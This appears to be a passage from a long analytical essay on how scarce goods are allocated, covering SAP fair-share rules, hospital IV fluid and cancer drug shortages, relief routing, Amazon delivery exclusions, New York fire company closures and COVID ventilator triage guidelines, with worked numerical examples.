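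Other SAP programs use fixed rules to divide the stock on hand. SAP's *Deployment Heuristic* lists four fair-share rules, A to D, for when demand exceeds supply. SAP illustrates rule D with 150 units and three locations that need 100 each. The other rows below apply rules A to C to the same shortage, with invented stock levels and quotas.

| Rule | What the split follows | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 |
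|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Planned demand, 100 each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | Equal percentage of target stock (same targets; 0, 30 and 60 units on hand) | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| C | Quotas of 50, 30 and 20 percent | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| D | Priority of the delivery route: 1, 2, 3 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

SAP calls all four rules fair-share rules, but rule D leaves one location with nothing. It gives priority to transport routes, not to the people they serve, so whoever numbered the routes when the company installed the software may have decided who would go without years later. Rule B takes account of the stock each location already has, but it is meant to bring every location to the same percentage of its target. If the newsvendor rule set a low target for a low-margin site, rule B will preserve the difference between that site's target and the others.

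SAP's optimizer also has a fair-share option. It divides each demand into segments and lowers the penalty from one segment to the next, so the program fills the first part of everyone's demand before it finishes anyone's. SAP's support note *Optimizer with fair-share fulfill lower non-delivery costs demand* describes a case with a supply of 700 units and two categories of demand, each for 500 units. The penalty for each undelivered unit was 80,000 in the first category and 82,000 in the second. The user had expected the optimizer to fill the second category completely before giving the first anything, but with four segments it delivered 250 units to the first and 450 to the second.

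A program that only minimized the stated penalties would have delivered 500 units to the second category and 200 to the first, for a total penalty of 300 × 80,000, or 24 million. The actual plan's total penalty is 250 × 80,000 plus 50 × 82,000, or 24.1 million. The fair-share option moved 50 units to the lower-priority category and raised the total penalty by 0.4 percent.

One category still got only 50 percent of its demand, while the other got 90 percent. Each segment contained 125 units. The first category received exactly two segments and the second received three and most of its fourth, so the program seems to have ranked the second category's last segment above the first category's third. The user could not have worked this out from 80,000 and 82,000 because, as an SAP training lesson explains, the software adds its own costs to even out deliveries. SAP recommends four or five segments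 and allows up to ten. In one exercise with four, it notes that fulfillment rates can differ by up to 25 percent.

Distance can also affect the ranking. In another of the lesson's exercises, three high-priority customers need 100 units each, 150 are in stock, and delivery takes zero, five and seven days. Each customer starts with a penalty of 11,000, and the software deducts 20 for each day of delivery time, leaving 11,000, 10,900 and 10,860. Although these penalties differ by just over 1 percent at most, a pure cost minimizer would deliver 100, 50 and 0 units, the same split as under rule D. SAP has students raise the distant customers' penalties by 100 and 140 to cancel the deduction, after which fair share gives each customer 50 units. A planner who had not taken the lesson might never learn that the nearest customer had an advantage.

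SAP also says it may be better to give the optimizer notional costs and track actual costs separately, since actual costs make the model harder to manage. This is reasonable engineering advice, and SAP suggests protecting small, sporadic demands by raising the penalties for not meeting them. But the penalties that determine who goes short may then not reflect anyone's estimate of what a shortage costs.

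Settings can also have no effect. According to SAP's *Outlining How to Achieve Fair Share for Demands*, which covers planning by individual orders, the optimizer ignores the portion sizes that planners can enter for a fair-share group and always distributes evenly.

### How a confirmed order can disappear

Planning determines where stock should go, but customers usually deal with the system that confirms their orders. SAP's system confirms orders first come, first served by default. SAP's *Acquiring a Basic Understanding of Backorder Processing (BOP)* describes a program that a company can then run to reassign the stock. The company sorts orders into groups and gives each group one of seven strategies.

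| Strategy | What happens to the orders in the group |
|---|---|
| Win | They get full confirmation for the requested date |
| Gain | They keep what they had or improve on it |
| Improve | They try to keep or improve what they had, but can lose it |
| Redistribute | They can end up better off, the same or worse off |
| Fill | They stay the same or end up worse off |
| Lose | They lose their confirmation |
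| Skip | They keep their confirmation and stay out of the process |

Suppose a clinic orders 80 of the 100 units in stock, and an hour later a hospital orders 60. Under first come, first served, the clinic gets 80 and the hospital gets 20. If the company puts the hospital in the Win group and the clinic in the Redistribute group, the hospital gets 60 and the clinic gets 40. If the clinic is in the Lose group instead, it gets nothing, and its 80 units become available to other groups.

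This can be an improvement on first come, first served, which rewards whoever has the staff to order early. SAP gives the example of an urgent order that arrives too late to get any stock. The names are also unusually clear, but they describe only what happens to an order. The company's reason for putting the clinic in Lose could be anything from medical urgency to an unpaid bill.

### Allocation by past purchases

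When a shortage is severe, many suppliers limit each customer to a share of what it bought in the past. Car makers have long done this with popular models. The industry calls the system turn-and-earn because a dealer earns a new car by selling, or turning, one it already has. Cachon and Lariviere studied the system in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999).

In one model, a supplier serves two identical dealers in separate markets. It reserves the difference between their previous sales for the dealer that sold more, then divides the rest equally. With 100 cars and previous sales of 60 and 40, it reserves 20 cars for the first dealer and splits the remaining 80, so the dealers get 60 and 40 again.

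Dealers who understand this push extra sales when business is slow to protect their share of cars when they are scarce. Since both do it, neither gains an advantage. The supplier's profits rise and the dealers' fall, and if capacity is very tight, the dealers lose more than the supplier gains. Many dealers felt that allocation favored urban dealerships over rural ones and established dealers over new ones.

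For hospitals, the bigger problem is that purchases are a poor measure of need. Suppose two hospitals each need 100 bags a week, but last year the first bought 100 and the second only 60 because its distributor kept running out. In a new shortage, the supplier ships half of past purchases, so the first gets 50 bags and the second gets 30. If those shipments become the next record, the second hospital will get three bags for every five sent to the first in every later shortage, even though their needs are equal. The same feedback loop could cause a village's need for vaccine to be left out of an agency's data. Suppliers can correct for it. Car makers generally protect dealers who lose sales to floods or blizzards, and some give new dealers extra cars.

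Suppliers accept these problems partly because allocating by current orders encourages customers to order more than they need. Under a proportional rule, two hospitals that each need and order 100 bags will get 75 each from a supply of 150. If one orders 200, it gets 100 and the other gets 50. If both order 200, each gets 75 again, but the supplier no longer knows what either needs. *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, which the same pair also published in 1999, shows that a broad class of rules has this weakness. A later model in *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* predicts that orders grow as capacity shrinks, which makes them less reliable in severe shortages, when the supplier most needs accurate information.

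Some rules encourage honest orders. A supplier could offer every customer the same maximum and share out whatever the smaller customers leave. If one hospital needs 100 bags, another needs 40 and there are 120, the smaller gets its 40 and the larger gets 80. Ordering more would not help the larger hospital, and the smaller one already has all it needs. But a large hospital may have many more patients to treat with the same maximum. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, conclude that no rule that encourages honest orders maximizes the retailers' total profit. Allocating by purchase history removes the incentive to inflate orders during a shortage, because nobody can change last year's purchases, but it doesn't measure this year's need.

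### The intravenous-fluid shortage of 2024

In late September 2024, flooding from Hurricane Helene closed a North Carolina factory where Baxter, a medical supplier, made about 60 percent of the intravenous fluids used in the United States. Baxter limited what each customer could order. The company said this would curb stockpiling and make equitable access more likely, according to HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff. The worry about stockpiling was realistic, since more than 80 percent of the hospital pharmacists in an earlier survey reported hoarding in response to shortages, according to UChicago Medicine's *Drug shortages*.

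*The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage* (Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Baxter divided its shipments according to each hospital's past orders and medical necessity. Baxter also set allocation levels by customer type. Until October 9, the level for the fluids in highest demand was 40 percent for customers who bought directly and 10 percent for distributors, according to the American Hospital Association bulletin *Baxter to Increase Allocations for IV Solution Supplies to Hospitals* (2024). Baxter then raised both to 60 percent and gave designated children's hospitals 100 percent because their patients were especially vulnerable.

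If those percentages applied to past orders, a hospital that normally used 1,000 bags a week could have bought 400 directly from Baxter, whereas a distributor would have received 100 to supply the same hospital. In the first days of the shortage, how a hospital bought its bags could have mattered more than anything about its patients, although distributors may have had their own stock to reduce the difference. Baxter openly prioritized children's hospitals by raising their allocation to 100 percent, and it gave its reason. But the priority applied to the hospital, so children in general hospitals did not automatically benefit.

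Evidence on who went short is limited. Gorgens and colleagues contacted 200 critical-care experts and received 17 survey responses, only two of them from rural hospitals. Eleven of the 17 hospitals had to limit which patients could receive fluids, and five canceled elective surgery, but none ran out completely. In six follow-up interviews, participants worried that smaller hospitals with fewer resources "tended to suffer more". One feared that some hospitals were canceling semi-urgent procedures while others continued profitable elective ones. These impressions fit what the stocking arithmetic and the purchase-history rule predict, but they come from a handful of doctors, mostly at large urban hospitals, and cannot establish that smaller hospitals fared worse.

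Large hospitals had ways to cope. The University of Utah's 817-bed hospital tracked its fluid supply in real time, changed its electronic ordering and held 33 meetings about the shortage. *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 16,000 admissions before and after these efforts began. Fluid use fell from 5.5 to 3.5 bags per admission. Deaths did not change significantly, but the odds of acute kidney injury rose slightly.

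By this measure, much of the fluid the hospital had been using was unnecessary, so a rule based on past purchases would have rewarded earlier waste. Such a rule can also penalize saving, because if a supplier based future shares on the hospital's purchases during those months, its 36 percent cut in use would reduce its claim in the next shortage by about as much.

The federal government did not take over the allocation. In a letter to hospitals, the health secretary encouraged manufacturers, wholesalers and distributors "to evaluate product allocation", according to CIDRAP's *IV fluid shortages worsened by Hurricane Helene likely to linger*.

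### Cancer drugs and Minnesota's published criteria

Shortages of cancer drugs last much longer than the fluid shortage did, and they were getting worse in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Cancer drug shortages worsen* (Jeffries, 2026). Ifosfamide, which treats testicular cancer and sarcomas, has been on the federal shortage list since June 12. It has no direct substitute, and by August some practices had less than a few weeks' supply, according to *ASCO Issues Warning Regarding Ifosfamide Shortage for Cancer Care* (OncLive, 2026). In September, NCCN (2026), an alliance of leading cancer centers, reported that 94 percent of the centers it surveyed were short of ifosfamide and 71 percent were short of carboplatin.

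These centers are among the best placed to find supplies. *Oncologists Face Serious Ethical Dilemmas Caused by Persistent Drug Shortages* reports that shortages disproportionately affect community hospitals and safety-net hospitals (which treat many uninsured patients). Purchasing power may be one reason, but *Methotrexate Scarcity Among Children's Oncology Group Institutions*, a survey by Menig, Militano and colleagues (2023), illustrates how hard it is to trace the cause.

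Methotrexate is part of many treatments that cure childhood cancers. Of 67 American centers that responded to a survey, 51 said a shortage of the drug affected them and the rest said it did not. Five had to turn away patients referred to them. Region did not explain the difference, and the researchers could not determine whether hospital size, buying groups or something else did. The researchers called for manufacturers and wholesalers to be more open about how they distribute scarce drugs. Without that information, nobody outside the supply chain can tell whether a center went short because of a deliberate priority, a default or bad luck.

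Long shortages also weaken the case for allocating by past purchases. The average American drug shortage had lasted 5.3 years in 2025, up from about two in 2019, according to CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*. After five years, recent purchases reflect only what a supplier and its competitors were able to ship. Purchases from before the shortage leave out clinics that have opened since and understate the needs of those that have grown.

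The Minnesota Department of Health's *Recommendations for Ethical Allocation of Oncology Medications in Shortage* (August 2026) offers an alternative to allocating drugs by purchases or prices. It divides shortages into three levels. In a mild shortage, staff avoid waste, round doses down and share supplies within the region. In a moderate one, they can accept substitutes with more side effects and restrict the drug to patients whom it might cure. They rank patients by expected benefit only in a critical shortage, when conserving more of the drug would put patients at significant risk of severe harm.

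The ranking depends on how likely the drug is to cure a patient, prolong survival or substantially hold back the disease; whether there is a suitable substitute; and whether current patients need the remaining supply to finish their treatment. If no more of the drug is likely to arrive, current patients generally come first. Clinicians should treat patients whose prognoses differ only slightly as morally equal. They must not consider race, immigration status or ability to pay, nor use age or disability as a criterion in itself. Even a patient whose treatment aims at a cure may have to give up the drug if their chance of doing well without it is already high and the drug would raise that chance only slightly.

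Like the newsvendor rule, these criteria compare what one more dose would achieve in different places, but they measure the patient's benefit instead of the seller's margin. They don't put a number on a "substantial" difference in prognosis, which leaves difficult judgments to clinicians, so two hospitals could apply them in good faith and rank the same patients differently. A family could still read the criteria and ask which one had counted against their child, which would be hard to do with a penalty of 80,000.

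The department also wants hospitals to share scarce drugs when some have been hit harder than others, so that a patient's chances depend less on where they are treated. That could offset some of the unfairness of purchase histories and sales channels. But the guidance has no legal force, and hospitals that follow it can share only the vials that suppliers choose to send them.

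## Who is reached last when vehicles are routed and stations placed?

Even when there is enough for everyone, a truck reaches some people before others. Suppose a relief depot lies between two towns. Town A, with 10 people, is 10 minutes' drive to the east, and Town B, with 100 people, is 20 minutes to the west. One truck carries enough for both, and the only road between the towns runs past the depot, so visiting both towns and returning takes 60 minutes in either order.

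If the truck goes to A first, it reaches A after 10 minutes and B after 40. If it goes to B first, it reaches B after 20 minutes and A after 50.

| Measure, in minutes | A first | B first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total driving time | 60 | 60 | No difference |
| Average arrival per town | 25 | 35 | A first |
| Latest arrival | 40 | 50 | A first |
| Average wait per person | 37.3 | 22.7 | B first |

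If roads take equally long in both directions, reversing a round trip doesn't change the driving time, but it makes the first stop the last. A program that minimizes driving time therefore rates both orders equally, and its choice may depend on which town comes first in the data file.

Going to A first delays B by 20 minutes, while going to B first delays A by 40. A planner minimizing the average arrival time per town or the latest arrival time therefore goes to A first, regardless of how many people live in each town. To minimize the average wait per person, the planner multiplies each delay by the number of people it affects. Going to A first adds 2,000 person-minutes of waiting in B, while going to B first adds 400 in A, so B comes first. The same is true whenever B has more than twice as many people as A.

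Minimizing the latest arrival is the max-min rule applied to time. It gets help to everyone within 40 minutes instead of 50, but the hundred people in B wait 40 minutes when they could have had help in 20. An agency that minimized the average wait per person would send the truck to A last after every storm.

### What relief-routing studies changed

Campbell, Vandenbussche and Hermann (2008), in *Routing for Relief Efforts*, compared the cheapest routes with routes that minimize the latest or the average arrival time. They used computational experiments to identify the kinds of problem in which the routes differ significantly. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya (2011), in *Decision-making tools for distribution networks in disaster relief*, report that minimizing arrival times got supplies to people faster but raised total transportation costs.

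Choosing the shortest round trip can at most double the longest wait. If some route reaches every town within two hours, the truck can drive home from the last one in at most two more, so the shortest round trip takes no more than four hours and no town waits longer than that. There is no such limit on the average wait. Suppose 20 villages lie a few minutes from the depot and one lies three hours away in the opposite direction. Visiting the distant village first uses no more fuel, but it makes the other 20 wait six hours instead of a few minutes.

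Huang, Smilowitz and Balcik weighted each arrival time by the amount of goods delivered. In the example, that favors B if its delivery is ten times as large. But a clinic waiting for a small box of insulin would count for less than a camp waiting for tents. *The multi-depot minimum latency problem with inter-depot routes* instead multiplies arrival time by the customer's need, which could put the insulin first if someone has estimated the need correctly.

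Once supplies run short, a planner also has to decide whether to equalize arrival times or the quantities delivered. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya found models of both kinds. Some minimize the latest arrival along with the total unmet demand, so a remote village may get a truck fairly soon but with little left on it. Others minimize the largest unmet demand along with total travel time, so the village gets a fairer share but may wait until the end of the day.

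They also interviewed 32 people from 21 organizations involved in relief. All the allocation policies the interviewees described aimed to meet an equal amount of need for everyone the organization had targeted, but the choice of targets could still exclude many people. Doctors Without Borders in Sudan and the United Nations in Niger had both restricted food aid to the most malnourished children and their families.

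Published guidance gave relief modelers little help. The Sphere Handbook, a set of standards agreed by hundreds of aid groups, specified that each person should get 2,100 calories a day and that agencies should provide aid according to need. As of 2011, it included no procedure for dividing food when there was too little to give everyone that amount. Neither did the emergency handbooks of Florida and South Carolina, two states that often face hurricanes.

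Smilowitz and Dolinskaya suggest putting speed and quantity first in the early days of a disaster, when time spent measuring need may be better spent delivering. They think equality suits the longer recovery. That is sensible if the early deliveries reach most places, but otherwise some villages begin the recovery far behind. More recent models pursue both aims together. For example, *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution* (Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr, 2025) combines efficiency with a Gini-based measure of inequality in shelters' unmet demand.

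### Deprivation costs

An optimizer that minimizes the average wait counts the tenth hour without water as no worse than the first. José Holguín-Veras and other transport researchers have proposed adding a deprivation cost to the objective. This is an estimate of how much people suffer from going without a good, and it rises faster the longer they wait.

Suppose one water truck serves a town of 100 people and a hamlet of 8, and can visit only one each day. A gap of *g* days between deliveries causes each person *g*² units of hardship, so a two-day gap is four times as bad as a one-day gap. If the truck alternates, everyone has two-day gaps, and each person bears an average of 2 units a day, or 216 a day for all 108 people.

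Now suppose the truck visits the hamlet once every *k* days and the town on all the others. In each cycle the town has a single two-day gap, and its other gaps last one day. The total hardship per day is then

100 + 200/*k* + 8*k*,

which is lowest, at 180, when *k* is 5. The hamlet goes five days between deliveries, while the town never goes more than two. Each person in the hamlet bears 5 units a day, compared with 1.4 in the town.

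Deprivation costs therefore don't guarantee an equal plan, even though they penalize long waits heavily. The program still adds up everyone's hardship, and 8 people can suffer a great deal before their total matches that of 100. A steeper curve helps. With *g*³ in place of *g*², the hamlet gets water every three days. But its wait then depends on an exponent that few people outside the planning team would think to question.

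The data behind the curve can also favor richer people. If analysts estimate hardship by asking how much people would pay for water, the poor may appear to suffer less because they have less money.

An agency could instead keep the original curve and forbid gaps of more than three days. Total hardship would rise from 180 to about 191, or 6 percent, and the agency could explain the limit to the hamlet in one sentence. Another approach compares people's deprivation directly. *Emergency Relief Routing Models for Injured Victims Considering Equity and Priority* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) includes "relative deprivation cost" among its objectives for routing aid to injured people. It has separate models for victims whose injuries are equally severe and for those whose injuries differ in severity.

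### Rationing along a route

The driver of a mobile food pantry often leaves the depot without knowing how many families will be waiting at each stop. If the driver gives every family what it needs, the truck can run out of food before the later stops.

Suppose the truck carries 100 parcels for two stops. The first always needs 80. The second needs 50 or 110, with equal probability, and the driver learns which only on arrival. Under a first-come, first-served rule, the first stop gets all 80 parcels it needs and the second gets the remaining 20. That is 40 percent of the second stop's need if it needs 50, and 18 percent if it needs 110.

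The driver could instead divide the load in proportion to the first stop's need and the second stop's expected need. Both are 80, so each stop gets 50 parcels. The first stop gets 62.5 percent of what it needs, and the second gets either 100 percent or 45 percent, depending on its actual need. This is much fairer, but the driver still has to guess the second stop's need.

Reversing the route means the driver no longer has to guess. The driver visits the unpredictable stop first, learns how many parcels it needs, and already knows that the other stop needs 80. If the total need is 130, each stop gets 77 percent of what it needs, and if the total is 190, each gets 53 percent.

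Gao, Iravani and Sinclair (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations*. When the driver uses the proportional rule, a stop with a fixed, known need should come last. Under certain conditions, the other stops should come in decreasing order of their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a stop's need divided by its average. Gao and colleagues note that Lien, Iravani and Smilowitz found a similar rule in 2014 for food pantry deliveries with two stops.

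Unusually, this logic favors small places. In the earlier hospital example, weekly demand varied by about 30 percent of its average at the rural hospital and 3 percent at the city one, so the truck should visit the rural hospital first. The proofs assume that all stops have the same average demand or the same variance, and these hospitals have neither in common, but simulations suggest that this order is nearly optimal in a broad range of cases.

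Gao and colleagues distinguish fairness on each trip from fairness over many trips. If two stops took turns receiving the whole load, they would receive the same amount on average, but one of them would get nothing on each trip. That might be tolerable for a weekly pantry if families can store food, but it would be disastrous after an earthquake.

Gao and colleagues compare two objectives. One maximizes the expected share of need met at the worst-served stop on the whole trip. It suits disasters, but the way it holds back stock tends to leave later stops with lower shares on average. A neighborhood always at the end of the route would lose out over a year. The other objective, which Lien and colleagues proposed, counts only the current stop and those ahead. It produces more equal averages over many trips, so Gao and colleagues recommend it for food banks.

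They tested the objectives on 7,776 simulated cases with three to six stops. As supplies rose from 10 to 60 percent of average need, both objectives improved, but the average gap between the best-served and worst-served stops on a trip grew to 25 percent. Under the max-min rule, the wider gap is not a failure because the worst-served stop also gained, but a manager who had promised equal treatment would consider it one.

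Planning the route and the shares together raised the objectives by at most 2 percent over the proportional rule on the worst possible route. It narrowed the gaps between stops by up to 10 percent, mainly because of the order of visits. Those gains would be smaller for a food bank that already used a reasonable order. The model also does not penalize distance, so if the most unpredictable village is at the end of a bad road, visiting it first could make everyone else wait.

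### Fewer people or smaller rations

Food agencies face the same shortage on a larger scale. Suppose an agency serves 900 people. A full monthly ration of 2,100 calories a day costs $10 a person, and registering and reaching each person costs another $2, for a total of $10,800. Donors then cut the budget by a third, to $7,200.

The agency can give full rations to 600 people and nothing to the other 300. If it serves all 900, it spends $1,800 on delivery and has $5,400 left for food, which buys each person 60 percent of a ration, or 1,260 calories a day. This option also provides a tenth less food in total, because more of the money goes to delivery.

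The better choice depends on what a partial ration achieves. If each lost calorie does more harm than the one before, equal rations do the least damage, for the same reason that alpha-fairness favors equal shares. But if 1,260 calories is too little to keep a small child from becoming malnourished, equal rations could leave every small child on the list malnourished. If only 600 people receive rations, some of the other 300 would probably eat from their neighbors' parcels, and the 600 would then get less than the agency's records show.

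The World Food Programme has a planning tool called Optimus, which chooses foods, suppliers and transport routes together. Such a tool can find the cheapest way to meet a nutritional target for a given number of people. This can help in a shortage, since money saved on shipping can buy food. But the target and the number of people are both inputs. If the budget is too small for the cheapest plan, somebody has to cut the ration or feed fewer people, and which one they cut depends on which they treat as fixed.

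In 2025 the agency expected about 40 percent less money than in 2024, and it cut both the number of people it served and the size of rations. In Somalia it announced that the number of people receiving emergency food would fall from 1.1 million in August to 350,000 in November. The 2026 cut in Gaza also reduced the number of people served. In Haiti the agency gave families half their usual monthly rations. Counting only the people assisted would make smaller rations look better than serving fewer people, whether or not half a ration was enough to live on.

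### Amazon's delivery zones

Commercial delivery companies also decide which neighborhoods to serve well. In April 2016 Bloomberg published an analysis of same-day delivery for members of Amazon's subscription service, Prime, who all paid the same $99 a year. In cities including Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in neighborhoods with same-day delivery, according to MIT Technology Review (2016).

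The two journalists were preparing a story about holiday shopping when they noticed that the service missed Chicago's South Side. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) explains that Amazon did not appear to publish a list of the ZIP codes it served. Customers had to look up their own, so nobody could see the pattern without collecting the results for whole cities.

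In Boston, Amazon's same-day delivery covered every neighborhood except Roxbury, where about 59 percent of residents were Black. Areas with the service surrounded Roxbury. Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury* quoted an Amazon vice president as saying, "Demographics play no role in it. Zero." GeekWire reported that Bloomberg had found no evidence that Amazon considered race, and that the company said it had started with ZIP codes where many Prime members lived.

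That explanation is plausible. A van that stops at every third house delivers more parcels an hour than one that stops at every thirtieth, so a program that minimizes the cost per parcel will favor areas with many members. *We offer every customer the same price* (CrystalDave, 2016) quotes Bloomberg, which called the approach logical on cost grounds but added that it can reinforce old inequalities where most members live in white areas. The rule can also perpetuate itself. Without same-day delivery, people in Roxbury had less reason to join, and low membership was the company's reason for leaving them out.

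Within days of Bloomberg's report, Amazon announced that same-day service in Roxbury would begin on April 26, according to When and Where in Boston's *Boston Globe reports that Amazon offers same-day delivery service* (2016). Since Amazon could start so quickly, it had probably not faced a serious practical obstacle. It may have judged the cost of serving Roxbury differently once leaving the neighborhood out had brought bad publicity.

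A later dispute in Washington, D.C., involved a deliberate exclusion. In June 2022 Amazon stopped using its own branded trucks in two ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River, where about 48,000 Prime members lived, and relied on outside carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service. The District sued in December 2024. The DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* reports that in 2021 more than 72 percent of Prime packages in the two ZIP codes arrived within two days. By 2023 the rate had fallen to 25 percent in one and 24 percent in the other. The rate for the whole District had risen to more than 74 percent, so a general slowdown cannot explain the drop.

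Amazon had a serious reason for changing its deliveries. A company source told the Washington Examiner that carjackers and armed robbers had attacked its drivers in the area several times (*Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits*, 2024). Amazon also said that customers saw estimated delivery times as they shopped, according to Smart Cities Dive. But the attorney general alleged that Amazon's representatives told members who complained that the delays were "never on purpose".

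An exclusion like this is a constraint in a routing program, which does not account for what the residents lose. Whoever imposed it weighed drivers' safety against the speed of residents' deliveries. Many people would accept that choice, and the attorney general agreed that Amazon had every right to make operational changes. He objected that the company had concealed the exclusion while charging the full price.

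Amazon settled in October 2026 for $8.25 million, including $7.25 million that will go back to members and a $1 million penalty. It had ended the exclusion in April, according to an official announcement reprinted in *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026). The settlement requires safeguards so that customers can make informed decisions if Amazon excludes an area again. Residents are now more likely to find out about an exclusion, but they still have no right to the faster service.

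### New York's fire companies

Fire departments keep their vehicles at fixed stations, so station locations determine who waits longest for help. In 1968 the New York City Fire Department and the New York City-Rand Institute, a research body linked to the RAND Corporation, began a joint project to cope with a rapid rise in demand.

One of its products was a formula for travel time. According to RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974), the inputs are a region's area, its number of fire companies, its alarm rate and how long companies spend on each alarm. The alarm rate multiplied by the time spent gives *b*, the average number of companies that are busy. If *n* companies are based in a region of area *A*, then *n* − *b* are free, and each has to cover an area of *A*/(*n* − *b*). Distance grows with the square root of area, so the average distance to a fire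 is roughly

*k*√(*A*/(*n* − *b*)),

where *k* depends on the layout of the streets. A further calculation turns distance into time.

Suppose two districts have equally hazardous buildings and each covers nine square miles. The first has 16 companies, of which 7 are busy on average, leaving 9 free. The second has 6 companies, of which 2 are busy on average, leaving 4 free. With *k* set to 1 for simplicity, the average distance is 1 mile in the first district and 1.5 miles in the second. An analyst who wants to equalize travel times and save money would close a company in the first district. Its average distance would rise only to 1.06 miles, still much shorter than the second district's.

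But the first district has more companies because it has more fires. On a night when 12 companies are busy, the closure leaves it with 3 free instead of 4, which raises the average distance by 15 percent, from 1.5 to 1.73 miles. Equal average travel times can therefore hide a larger loss of protection on the worst nights in the district with the most fires.

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, a 1975 account of the project. The city based such changes partly on the travel-time model. In areas with many fires, the department also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less serious. Like the driver who holds back food parcels, the dispatcher gives the current caller less so that some companies are left for the next.

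The modelers knew that travel time was only a proxy for what mattered. In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) discussed using such internal measures in place of broader ones, and how to handle rare but important events such as deaths. Specialists therefore knew about the proxy, but South Bronx residents were unlikely to have read the report.

The project's best-known critics are the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who obtained its reports in 1973. Their *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017) argues that recommendations made between 1969 and 1976 were largely to blame for the fires that destroyed much of the South Bronx. *1970s South Bronx building fires*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives estimates of 200 to 400 deaths and 250,000 people left without housing between about 1972 and 1984. It also blames landlords who paid people to burn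 unprofitable buildings.

The modelers replied in 1980 with *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*. It opens with the complaint that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations and did not address the paper they were supposed to be critiquing, Jan Chaiken's 1978 article on passing emergency-service models to the agencies that would use them. That is a fair point about academic procedure, but it has no bearing on whether the closures made the fires worse.

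The dates and numbers give the modelers a better defence. Demand was rising steeply before the first closures, so the closures cannot have started the crisis. The six companies disbanded in 1972 were 1.6 percent of the total. Slower fire engines also don't explain why landlords paid for arson. Even so, a small cut could have done more harm than the travel-time formula implies. If fire guts one building because engines arrive late, families may leave the buildings next to it, and empty buildings are easier to burn.

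To measure the effect of the closures, researchers would have to compare neighborhoods that lost fire companies with similar ones that kept them, while accounting for arson and abandoned buildings. The closures plausibly made some fires worse, but without such a comparison researchers can't establish that they caused most of the destruction.

RAND did not publish initial findings on the link between distance and damage until five years after the first closures, in *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977). The study used records of 115,000 building fires in New York between 1968 and 1970, and counted a fire as serious if it destroyed more than 15 percent of a building's contents. An estimated 3 to 7 percent of fires were already serious when the department dispatched the first company. Many of the others would have stayed small anyway, but a longer drive could mean more damage from any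 that were still growing.

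## Who would have lost a ventilator under triage rules?

As COVID-19 cases rose in March 2020, American hospitals feared that they would soon run short of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients whose lungs are failing. A COVID-19 patient often needed a ventilator for two weeks or more, so it could not quickly go to someone else. Many states had plans, known as crisis standards of care, for choosing which patients would get one. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found public guidelines for 26 states.

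### How the plans ranked patients

Fifteen of the 26 guidelines used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and nervous system), so the worst possible score is 24. Doctors designed it to describe how sick a patient was, not to choose between patients.

New York's 2015 guideline has three steps. Doctors first exclude patients who would die almost immediately even with treatment, such as some whose hearts stopped with nobody present. They then sort the rest by SOFA score into red (up to 7), yellow (8 to 11) and blue (12 or more). Red patients come first, and blue patients get a ventilator only if one is left over. A lottery decides among patients of the same color. Finally, doctors recalculate the score after 48 hours and again after 120. They can reclassify a patient who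 has not improved enough as blue and give the ventilator to someone else.

The published guideline assigned no color to a score of exactly 7. Researchers who later tested it put patients with that score in red, but a hospital using the guideline would have had to choose a color during an emergency.

Eleven other states excluded patients with certain conditions outright. In some, these included people on dialysis, who can live for years. The treatment that the Seattle committee once rationed could now disqualify a patient from a ventilator. Twenty-two guidelines discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another, though Colorado's allowed this only after 14 to 21 days. Eleven did not discuss who should make the decisions. None mentioned any test of whether its rules worked.

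Suppose a hospital has one ventilator left and three patients who will die without it. Carol arrived first, then Ann, then Bill.

| Patient | Age | SOFA score | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Years of life left if they survive | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 72 | 4 | 80% | 12 | 9.6 |
| Bill | 30 | 6 | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| Carol | 55 | 10 | 40% | 28 | 11.2 |

Ann, Bill and Carol each rank first under one triage rule and last under another. To save the most lives, the hospital ranks them Ann, Bill, Carol. To save the most life-years, it multiplies each patient's chance of survival by the years they would have left, which gives Bill, Carol, Ann. First come, first served gives Carol, Ann, Bill.

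Real plans complicate this by grouping scores into bands. In New York, Ann and Bill are both in the red band, so a lottery decides between them even though Ann is more likely to survive. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely copied system from Pennsylvania whose top band ends at a score of 5, so Ann would get the ventilator without a lottery. With New York's bands, the outcome would also depend on the tie-break. Six states favored younger patients, which would give Bill the ventilator, while five considered going by order of arrival, which would give it to Ann.

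### Testing New York's guideline on real patients

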